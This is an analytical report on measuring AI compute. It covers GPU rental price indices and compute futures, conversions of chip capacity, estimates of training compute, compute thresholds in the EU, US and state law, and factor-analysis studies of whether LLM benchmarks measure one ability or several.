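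A survey can cover one-year contracts. Every month, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 market participants, including neoclouds and buyers, what GPU rentals cost. It publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range for one-year H100 contracts and checks the results against transaction data and deals it helps arrange. Because the range is explicitly limited to these contracts, a company that has one can compare its own rate directly.

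The range for March was 70 cents wide, from $2.00 to $2.70, and half of the prices fell outside it. The underlying contracts are private, so users have to trust that respondents reported accurately and that SemiAnalysis chose them well. A monthly figure is also slow for a trader who needs a price today.

SemiAnalysis's hourly composite combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and services that compare or route rentals, along with surveys for the H100. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour. The index is a weighted mean that gives hyperscalers more weight, and SemiAnalysis describes its target only as the market price of renting the chip. SemiAnalysis rejects implausible jumps, carries a missing price forward for a limited time and phases in new survey results gradually. It also adjusts for providers that enter or leave, so that losing one cheap provider does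 not register as a price increase.

In choosing sources for its composite, SemiAnalysis prefers those whose prices have changed over time to those with static list prices. This removes stale data, but if most providers keep their on-demand rates unchanged for months, the composite will show more price movement than the market. SemiAnalysis does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't calculate the size of this effect.

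The two indices from this one company went separate ways during the shortage:

| Month | Hourly composite (dollars) | One-year contract, midpoint of range (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 1.85 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.775 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.35 |

Between October and March, the one-year contract price rose by 38% while the composite fell by 1%. The two had previously moved together, and their levels had a correlation of 0.99 over the seven periods from late 2023 to the second quarter of 2025, when rents were falling. Anyone who used the composite as a stand-in for contract prices because of that correlation would have missed the shortage.

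This supports SemiAnalysis's main argument against posted prices, that providers often update them only after contract prices have changed. SemiAnalysis has an interest in making this argument because it sells more detailed contract data, but its own composite is evidence for it. This evidence is not conclusive, because the composite mixes posted prices with other sources and its weights could explain part of the gap.

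### The case for several prices

CCIR rejects a single price per chip. Its *Three Tiers of Intelligence Factory* (2026) argues that no single throughput figure can determine what a GPU hour is worth, because the useful work a customer gets from a GPU depends on the job, the software and how well the machines work together at scale. CCIR therefore sorts operators into grades, as oil traders do with crude. Traders grade crude by whether it is light or heavy, which anyone can test, because a refinery's yield is hard to standardize.

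Grading makes each price easier to interpret but bases it on less data. CCIR spreads prices from 26 operators across three tiers and several chips. Between April 26 and May 5, its tier 3 rate for the B200 rose 59%, from $3.77 to $5.98, while the tier 2 rate fell 8%. Prices of nearly identical hardware seldom diverge that sharply in nine days, so a change in which operators supplied prices seems a likelier explanation. If so, the rate for a grade with few contributors partly reflects which operators contributed that day.

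Bloomberg describes a combinatorial auction, which can price different products without grouping them into one category. Buyers bid on packages and state which substitutes they would accept. A buyer might prefer B200s but agree to take more hours on H100s at a slightly lower price. Software then calculates prices and the best allocation of every chip for every hour. This would produce real trades with known terms, but it requires many buyers and sellers to take part.

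Exchanges have mostly moved the other way, toward common units. CME and Silicon Data have a conversion unit based on the H100, and in July ICE (2026) announced a second set of futures, on a NATIVX index that adjusts the price of compute for energy. A common unit lets more trades count toward one price, but it also makes the conversion rate part of the measurement. If a customer's software can't use a newer chip's extra speed, the adjusted price won't match what an hour on that chip is worth to them.

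New hardware adds to the difficulty. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points out that a new generation of chips arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a 12-month contract could be obsolete before it ends. CME plans to list contracts up to 36 months ahead. The problem looks less serious than it once did, because customers were renewing H100 rentals in early 2026 at the rates they had agreed two or three years before, with some renewals running through 2028.

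### Basis risk

The difference between a futures index and a company's own rent is called the basis, and basis risk is the risk that this difference changes while the hedge is in place. A constant difference does not weaken the hedge. If the index is always 50 cents above the company's rent and both rise by 20 cents, the futures still pay out the 20 cents.

The SemiAnalysis figures show that a hedge tied to the hourly composite can lose money even when contract rents rise. Suppose that in October 2025 a company renting one H100 on a one-year contract had hedged a month's rent (730 hours) with futures that paid out on the composite, although no such futures existed. By March the price of a new one-year contract had risen by $0.65 an hour, or $474.50 for the month. The composite had fallen by $0.04 an hour, so the hedge would have lost $29.20 on top of the higher rent.

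The correlation of changes gives a general measure of the problem. If ρ is the correlation between changes in the company's rent and changes in the index, the best possible hedge leaves this share of the variance in costs:

Remaining variance = 1 − ρ²

With a correlation of 0.9, a hedge still leaves the company with 19% of the original variance, or about 44% of the original standard deviation. SemiAnalysis's two series have a correlation of −0.27 across the eight monthly changes between July 2025 and March 2026. Eight changes are too few for a precise estimate, but a company with one-year contracts has no reason from these data to trust a hedge based on the composite.

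The largest users of compute may gain the least from an index of on-demand GPU prices. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*, notes that the most heavily traded private AI companies signed contracts years ago that took them off the hourly market. An on-demand index can be accurate and still be a poor measure of their costs. It is much more useful to a small neocloud that rents machines by the hour.

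Investors also cannot measure demand for AI from rental prices alone. Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), as quoted by the CFTC, explains that the price of compute reflects both the cost of building and running data centers and the value of the work done in them. Both changed in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that some types of memory cost four or five times as much as a year earlier, which made new servers more expensive and delayed some projects, while AI agents were adding to demand. The 38% rise in one-year rents combines these effects.

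### The regulator's standard

CFTC staff have to decide whether an index is good enough to settle the futures. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) sets out the standard. An exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. If a contract settles in cash, its settlement price has to be a reliable indicator of value in the cash market, where people buy the compute itself. The price also has to be commercially acceptable, publicly available and timely, and the market behind it must have enough trading and not be easy to manipulate.

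In its request, the CFTC asks the public to identify a compute price series that qualifies, and to suggest what the agency should do if none does. In its preliminary view, compute may not yet be uniform, standardized or heavily traded enough to support a normal futures market. It also believes that private two-party deals account for most of the market's economic value and are usually undisclosed.

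Every existing design for a GPU rental price index has a weakness. Advertised prices are public and timely, but they may not reliably show what most customers pay. Trades are better evidence of value, although spot trades cover only part of the market and outsiders may be unable to verify them. Surveys reach the private deals, but would probably be too slow if published monthly. Combining the sources, as SemiAnalysis does, widens the coverage but makes the result harder to check.

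The CFTC asks whether anyone has audited or independently verified the transaction data, and what they found. It also asks whether it should allow contracts that settle on data it may be unable to observe. A published audit of Ornn's trades could confirm that they took place at the recorded prices, but it would not show that they represent the market. The CFTC also raises the possibility that providers could influence the indices, a concern familiar to regulators from the Libor interest-rate scandal.

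The amounts at stake could be large. The CFTC cites Bandi's estimate that the computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US output.

### Where the futures stand

CME and ICE were still preparing to launch their futures at the end of October. CME has set the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, one chip for an average month, so a one-cent change in the index changes the contract's value by $7.30. The CFTC's comment period ran for 60 days from August 21 and ended 15 days after CME's original launch date. ICE's contracts on the Ornn and NATIVX indices also need approval. In September, Nodal Exchange and the data firm Compute Desk announced futures on Compute Desk's rental index, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*.

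People can already bet on GPU rents elsewhere. On July 14, Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated prediction market, opened weekly and monthly contracts on the B200, H200 and A100 that pay out according to Ornn's index. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why CME's contract needed a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product. FalconX, a trading firm, has also arranged a private forward contract on Ornn's H100 index.

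Which index becomes standard may depend more on early trading than on accuracy. The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts* compares the contest to the one between oil futures in the 1980s and predicts that the exchange with the most early trading will set the industry's reference price. Traders have good reason to choose a busy exchange, because contracts are easier to buy and sell there. A company with a three-year lease would still need to check whether the winning index tracks the rent it pays.

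## Counting computing power and using it as a sign of capability

The price of renting a GPU depends on the provider and the length of the contract, but the chip does the same arithmetic regardless. Lawmakers have used counts of that arithmetic to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. This assumes that the count is correct and that more computation means more capability. These are separate assumptions, because a count can be accurate to within a few percent and still be a poor guide to what a model can do.

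### Peak rates and achieved rates

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it could perform if its arithmetic units never had to wait. In practice they wait for data from memory or other chips, and how long they wait depends on the job.

Supercomputer rankings show how much this matters, because many machines run two tests. High Performance Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 list, solves a dense system of linear equations. It reuses each number many times after loading it onto the chip, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. HPCG solves equations in which most coefficients are zero, so the machine spends most of its time fetching data. HPCG is meant to complement Linpack (HPCG, 2025).

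The Chinese system LineShine ranked first on Linpack in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That was about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It also ranked first on HPCG, but at 0.8% of its peak. The table uses the HPCG scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026); a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s.

| System | Linpack (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
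|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (United States) | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

The supercomputer El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on the Linpack benchmark but only 9% faster on another benchmark, HPCG. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), Fugaku ranked seventh on Linpack and second on HPCG. Both scores are accurate, and which machine has more useful computing power depends on the work. Neither score applies to AI, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and AI chips mostly work with 16 or 8 bits.

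MLPerf is the usual test for AI hardware. Its training suite measures how fast a system can train a model to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf, describes the suite as full-system tests of models, software and hardware. It is meant to measure the performance buyers get, which a specification sheet cannot show.

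The same chip can do much better on MLPerf after its software improves, even though its peak rate stays the same. In the November round, tuning raised AMD's results on unchanged hardware by about 20% and Nvidia's by 20% to 85%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, and Hardwareluxx could not compare the largest clusters because they had not all run the same ones. The tests are also short. NVIDIA reports 7.07 minutes for Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs, or about 965 GPU-hours. Meta needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, on older chips, to train the model in full. A seven-minute test can't show how well a cluster keeps running through months of hardware failures.

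### Epoch AI's conversion to H100-equivalents

No one runs MLPerf on all the world's chips, so estimates of global computing power use peak rates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each type of chip into Nvidia H100s:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit rate / H100's peak 8-bit rate)

Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the peak performance of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. By January 2026, the total for all AI chips sold was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

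The number of chips is an estimate. Most companies do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from their revenue. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI also counts chips not yet installed and does not subtract retired chips. These errors affect growth rates less than totals. For example, if every quarter's figure were 20% too high, the growth rate would still be correct.

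Epoch AI calls the conversion an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. It counts the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on China, as 0.15 of an H100. But by Nvidia's specifications, the H20 reads from memory about a fifth faster than the H100 (4.0 against 3.35 terabytes per second). When memory speed is the main limit, as it often is in running a language model, an H20 would perform far better than 0.15 of an H100.

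### Why capacity to run agents grew faster

In November, Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on inference, meaning running a finished model rather than training one. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent.

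In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the agent figure. It reports that the modelled agent job has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones per request, so a chip needs a large memory that it can read quickly.

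The two rates differ mainly because buyers switched to newer chips. In Li's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but a much smaller lead in peak operations. By mid-2026, GB300s and Nvidia's other Blackwell chips made up 50% of peak capacity but 73% of agent capacity, so they provide 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak capacity as the remaining chips.

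The agent figure is still a calculation from specifications. When Epoch AI checked it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled about half the predicted load. If all chips fall short by half, the 4.6-fold growth estimate still holds. If only Blackwell chips such as the GB300 do, perhaps because their software is less mature, growth could be as low as 2.9-fold, not far above the rate for peak capacity. The check covered only one chip and one model, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

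Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly in the future. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2 instead of eight. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that sales of raw computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

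### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making one model. An estimate can start from the model's size. If N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The resulting formula, about six operations per parameter for each token, leaves out the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This step takes more computation as the text gets longer. Including it would add about 4% to 8% to the total for Llama 3.1 405B at the text length Meta used for most of the training.

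The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × time × peak rate × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's documentation gives 30.84 million hours on H100s, which covers both chips and time. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta reports utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%:

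(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 4.39 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first estimate is within 0.3% of Meta's own total of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta almost certainly multiplied the same three numbers, so the match mainly checks the arithmetic and is no evidence that the total is right.

The hardware estimate is the independent comparison because it also uses how long the GPUs ran. It is 16% above Meta's total, or 10% to 24% across the range of reported utilization. Lost time probably explains part of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions during one 54-day period, though the GPUs were doing useful work more than 90% of the time. If a tenth of all GPU hours produced nothing, the estimate falls to 3.95 × 10²⁵, which is 4% above Meta's total. Some hours may also have gone to work after the main training run, which Meta's total excludes.

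Even these two estimates are not completely independent, because engineers measure utilization by calculating how many operations a model needs per token, essentially with the first formula, and multiplying by the tokens processed per second. If the 6 in that formula were wrong, both estimates would be wrong in the same way. The GPU hours are still a check on the number of tokens, because Meta would have needed about twice the GPU time to train on twice as many tokens as it reported.

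Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them can greatly overstate training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion at a time, as MLCommons notes. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reports, the correct estimate of training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

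The peak rate and utilization figure in the hardware formula must also be for the same number format. DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million GPU-hours imply a utilization of 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak rate, or 17% of their 8-bit peak rate. Combining the 35% with the 8-bit rate would double the compute estimate.

### Why outsiders can rarely check recent models

Llama 3.1 405B is unusual because Meta published its parameter count, training tokens, GPU-hours and utilization. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training compute of GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading American developers now mostly do the same for their best models. Without those figures, both formulas give at best a rough estimate.

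The hardware formula can at least give an upper limit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But an outsider doesn't know how many of the chips were used for one model, or for how long.

In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was a year old by then, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so larger runs had probably taken place without enough public information to estimate their compute.

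Newer training methods also make the first formula less complete. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating an answer takes computation even if the developer discards it, but discarded answers aren't included in the count of training tokens. Developers also use existing models to write training text. Two engineers could honestly report different totals for the same model because they disagree about which of this work counts as training.

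### The case for compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and its result may depend on how hard the evaluators try.

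Large training runs are also difficult to hide. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of the 16-bit peak takes about 70 million H100-hours. Finishing in 90 days would take 32,500 H100s. They would need about 46 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a site draws roughly twice its chips' rated power. At this spring's rental prices for one-year contracts, the GPU time would cost $140 million to $190 million. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would be easier to hide, because it needs only 3,250 H100s and less than 5 megawatts over the same period, which would not stand out among ordinary data centers.

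Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models for notification and testing. They do not claim that it measures risk accurately, and they say it should not determine on its own what precautions a developer must take. The filter works if it selects most of the models that need attention and few that don't, even if it doesn't rank the ones it selects.

### The thresholds in law

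| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes the model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to notify, test and reduce risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
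| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 |

Under California's law, only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. The state counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU counts the computing power used for all work intended to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data.

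The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept both formulas above and allow an error of up to 30%. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by less than that, and both are well above 10²⁵ and well below 10²⁶. For a model this far from the thresholds, a perfect count would not change any developer's duties. Most disagreement about the thresholds is over whether the count is a good sign of capability.

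### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from the year before, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in compute was smaller, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the first formula, the weaker model still took about five times as much compute.

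Better algorithms account for much of this change. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026. The requirement would fall by a factor of 4 over that period if the halving time were 14 months, and by a factor of nearly 50 if it were 5 months.

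The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Regulators have to keep raising the threshold if they want to cover only the most advanced models, but lowering it if they want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the threshold, so they disagree with Hooker more about whether an updated threshold is worth having than about fixed ones.

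DeepSeek provided the clearest counterexample in early 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that its reasoning model R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, came within five points of the top American models on Arena, a leaderboard of human preferences. On an Elo-type scale, a five-point lead means that people would prefer the leading model's answer about 50.7% of the time. V3's training compute was only a third of the EU threshold, and a modest addition for R1 would not have brought the total up to that threshold. Arena measures which answers people like, so R1's score is weaker evidence that it matched the leaders on dangerous skills.

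Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also weaken the link between compute and capability. The weaker model benefits from someone else's computation, little of which is counted in its own total. Heffernan reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months over China, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve at the rate above, the two together grow about 14-fold a year, so a rough calculation also gives a lead of about 13 months without distillation. But this agreement is only weak confirmation, because the think tank based its analysis on the ECI and the growth rates also come from Epoch AI's researchers.

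A developer can also use more computation after training. By the same arithmetic as before, a model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. Generating 100,000 reasoning tokens instead of 1,000 multiplies the computation behind an answer by about 100 without changing the model's training total. The software around a model also affects its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

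Training compute doesn't reliably rank the leading models by capability. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that OpenAI got more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from a larger first training run. GPT-5 was the more capable model despite using less training compute. This is evidence against using compute as a capability score, but hardly against using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which both models almost certainly exceed.

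Compute and capability are strongly correlated overall, partly because both have risen over time, and compute adds little to a prediction of capability once the model's release date is known. For a regulator, it matters more how many risky models fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 falls below it despite ranking near the top of a major leaderboard. The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance or number of users, although this means relying on the kinds of measures that a compute threshold lets it do without.

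## Do benchmarks measure one ability or several?

A single capability score makes most sense if benchmarks mostly measure one ability. Benchmarks could agree because they do, or because they measure several abilities that improved together. Researchers mostly use factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence, to decide between these explanations, and have found between one and eight factors.

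### How factor analysis works

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" as the reason. Factor analysis turns that idea into an equation for each score:

z = λf + e

Here z is a model's score on a test, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The factor f is unobserved, the loading λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is everything specific to that test, including noise. With several factors, each test has a loading for each factor.

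If one factor accounts for all the correlation between tests, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. For example, invented tests of mathematics, coding, trivia and translation might have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Mathematics and coding should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If they correlated at 0.85 while the other pairs stayed as predicted, no single factor could reproduce all six correlations. An analyst might then add a second factor on which only mathematics and coding load.

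Squaring a test's loading on a factor gives the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81% for mathematics and 36% for translation. Common variance is the part that all the factors together account for, and the first factor accounts for the largest share of it. Zhu, for example, extracted three factors from twelve benchmarks. Each benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total is 12. The factors account for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 of it, or 10.45 together, and the other 1.55 is specific to single benchmarks. The first factor's share of common variance is 7.79 / 10.45, or 74.5%. If Zhu had kept only one factor, its share would have been 100% by definition, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows how many factors the analyst kept.

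### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

Adding a factor always improves the fit, so an analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Most rules use eigenvalues. Each successive dimension of the data has an eigenvalue, which measures the variance it accounts for in units of one test's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than a table of random numbers of the same size would usually produce. Other rules weigh the improvement in fit against the added complexity, or add factors until they explain a set share of the variance.

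Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models from a public leaderboard. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical mental tests in people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the total variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one factor, which accounts for 75% of the total variance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpret as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next word). Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment.

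| Study | Models | Tests | Stopping rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then quality of fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method (fit against simplicity) | 3 |
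| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

The studies differ in their models and tests, and also in the threshold for counting a factor. Kaiser's rule requires a factor to account for at least as much variance as one test, which is 8.3% of the total with 12 tests but only 2.3% with 44. Parallel analysis becomes less strict as the number of models grows, because random numbers produce smaller chance patterns in a larger table. Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91, far below the 1.57 needed with 96 models. With Kearns's 4,395 models, the threshold is only slightly above 1. The rules can disagree even on one dataset, and Zhu's would have four factors under a common rule that rewards better fit.

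Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of their 12 tests come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They also found that a single factor fitted the scores poorly, although parallel analysis had indicated one, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

The number of factors is therefore not a reliable count of abilities, and Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the only correct number. Something that raises one ability while lowering another would be better evidence that they are separate. Burnell and colleagues may have found such a case. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modeling factor (−0.50), which a single ability could not explain. But only eight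 of the 29 models had this training, all of them date from before spring 2023, and the three-factor solution fitted the data badly.

### Release date and model size as shared causes

AI benchmark scores tend to rise together because newer models are better at nearly everything, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that the benchmarks measure the same ability. Similarly, shoe size and reading scores rise together among schoolchildren aged 6 to 16 because both increase with age.

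Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from models' release dates. A straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Those trends alone would produce a correlation of about 0.58 between the two benchmarks (the square root of 0.47 × 0.72).

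Krakauer then subtracted the trend from each of five benchmarks and analyzed what was left for the 19 models with complete scores. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of total variance explained by the first dimension fell from 90% to 77%. The trend therefore accounts for only part of the general factor, since models that were good for their release date on one benchmark were still usually good for their date on the others.

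Removing the trend over time from benchmark scores can also remove real progress in ability, because later models have better data and training methods. The adjusted scores show only whether benchmarks agree about models of the same age.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. The first dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer accepts that four models are far too few to establish this. Three of the four benchmarks were also nearly saturated by then, so small errors could reorder the best models.

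Krakauer also argues that benchmarks become mostly negatively correlated once the general factor is removed, with an average correlation of −0.24. Arithmetic nearly guarantees that average, so it is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If one score is above zero, the others must be below it on average, and with five benchmarks this forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, and word problems and coding at 0.53, which may reflect two groups of skills.

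Model size is another reason benchmark scores correlate. Kearns used 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts each score from a model's number of parameters. Subtracting these predictions from the scores lowered the average correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first dimension's share of total variance from 62% to 49%. Size, like date, therefore explains some of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

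Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. In a standard factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In Kearns's own model, which includes the effect of size, three factors replaced it, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. However, a version that ignored size and only converted the scores to a logistic scale gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adjusting for size had little effect. On Zhu's data, a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The share evidently depends partly on choices unrelated to what models can do.

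The model with size built in also predicted hidden scores somewhat better than a rival method, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks. A factor that follows size could also still be measuring ability, because larger AI models may score higher by being more able.

### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

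Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that academic tests don't. The data come from a July 6, 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which covers twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work: two test tool use in customer service and banking, one tests work at a computer terminal, and the fourth is GDPval. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

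Zhu set the hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis. The first factor's share was 74.5%, well above the pass mark of 50%. The factor also rose with release date, which accounted for half of its variation (R² = 0.505). Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered the share by 14.9 points, to 59.6%. The pass mark was a drop of 15 points, so Zhu reported a failure. The near miss matters less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. With one entry per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24 points.

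After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. But a test of difficult coding tasks and a test of broad factual knowledge also loaded mainly on it, so "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor.

In the other test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1.

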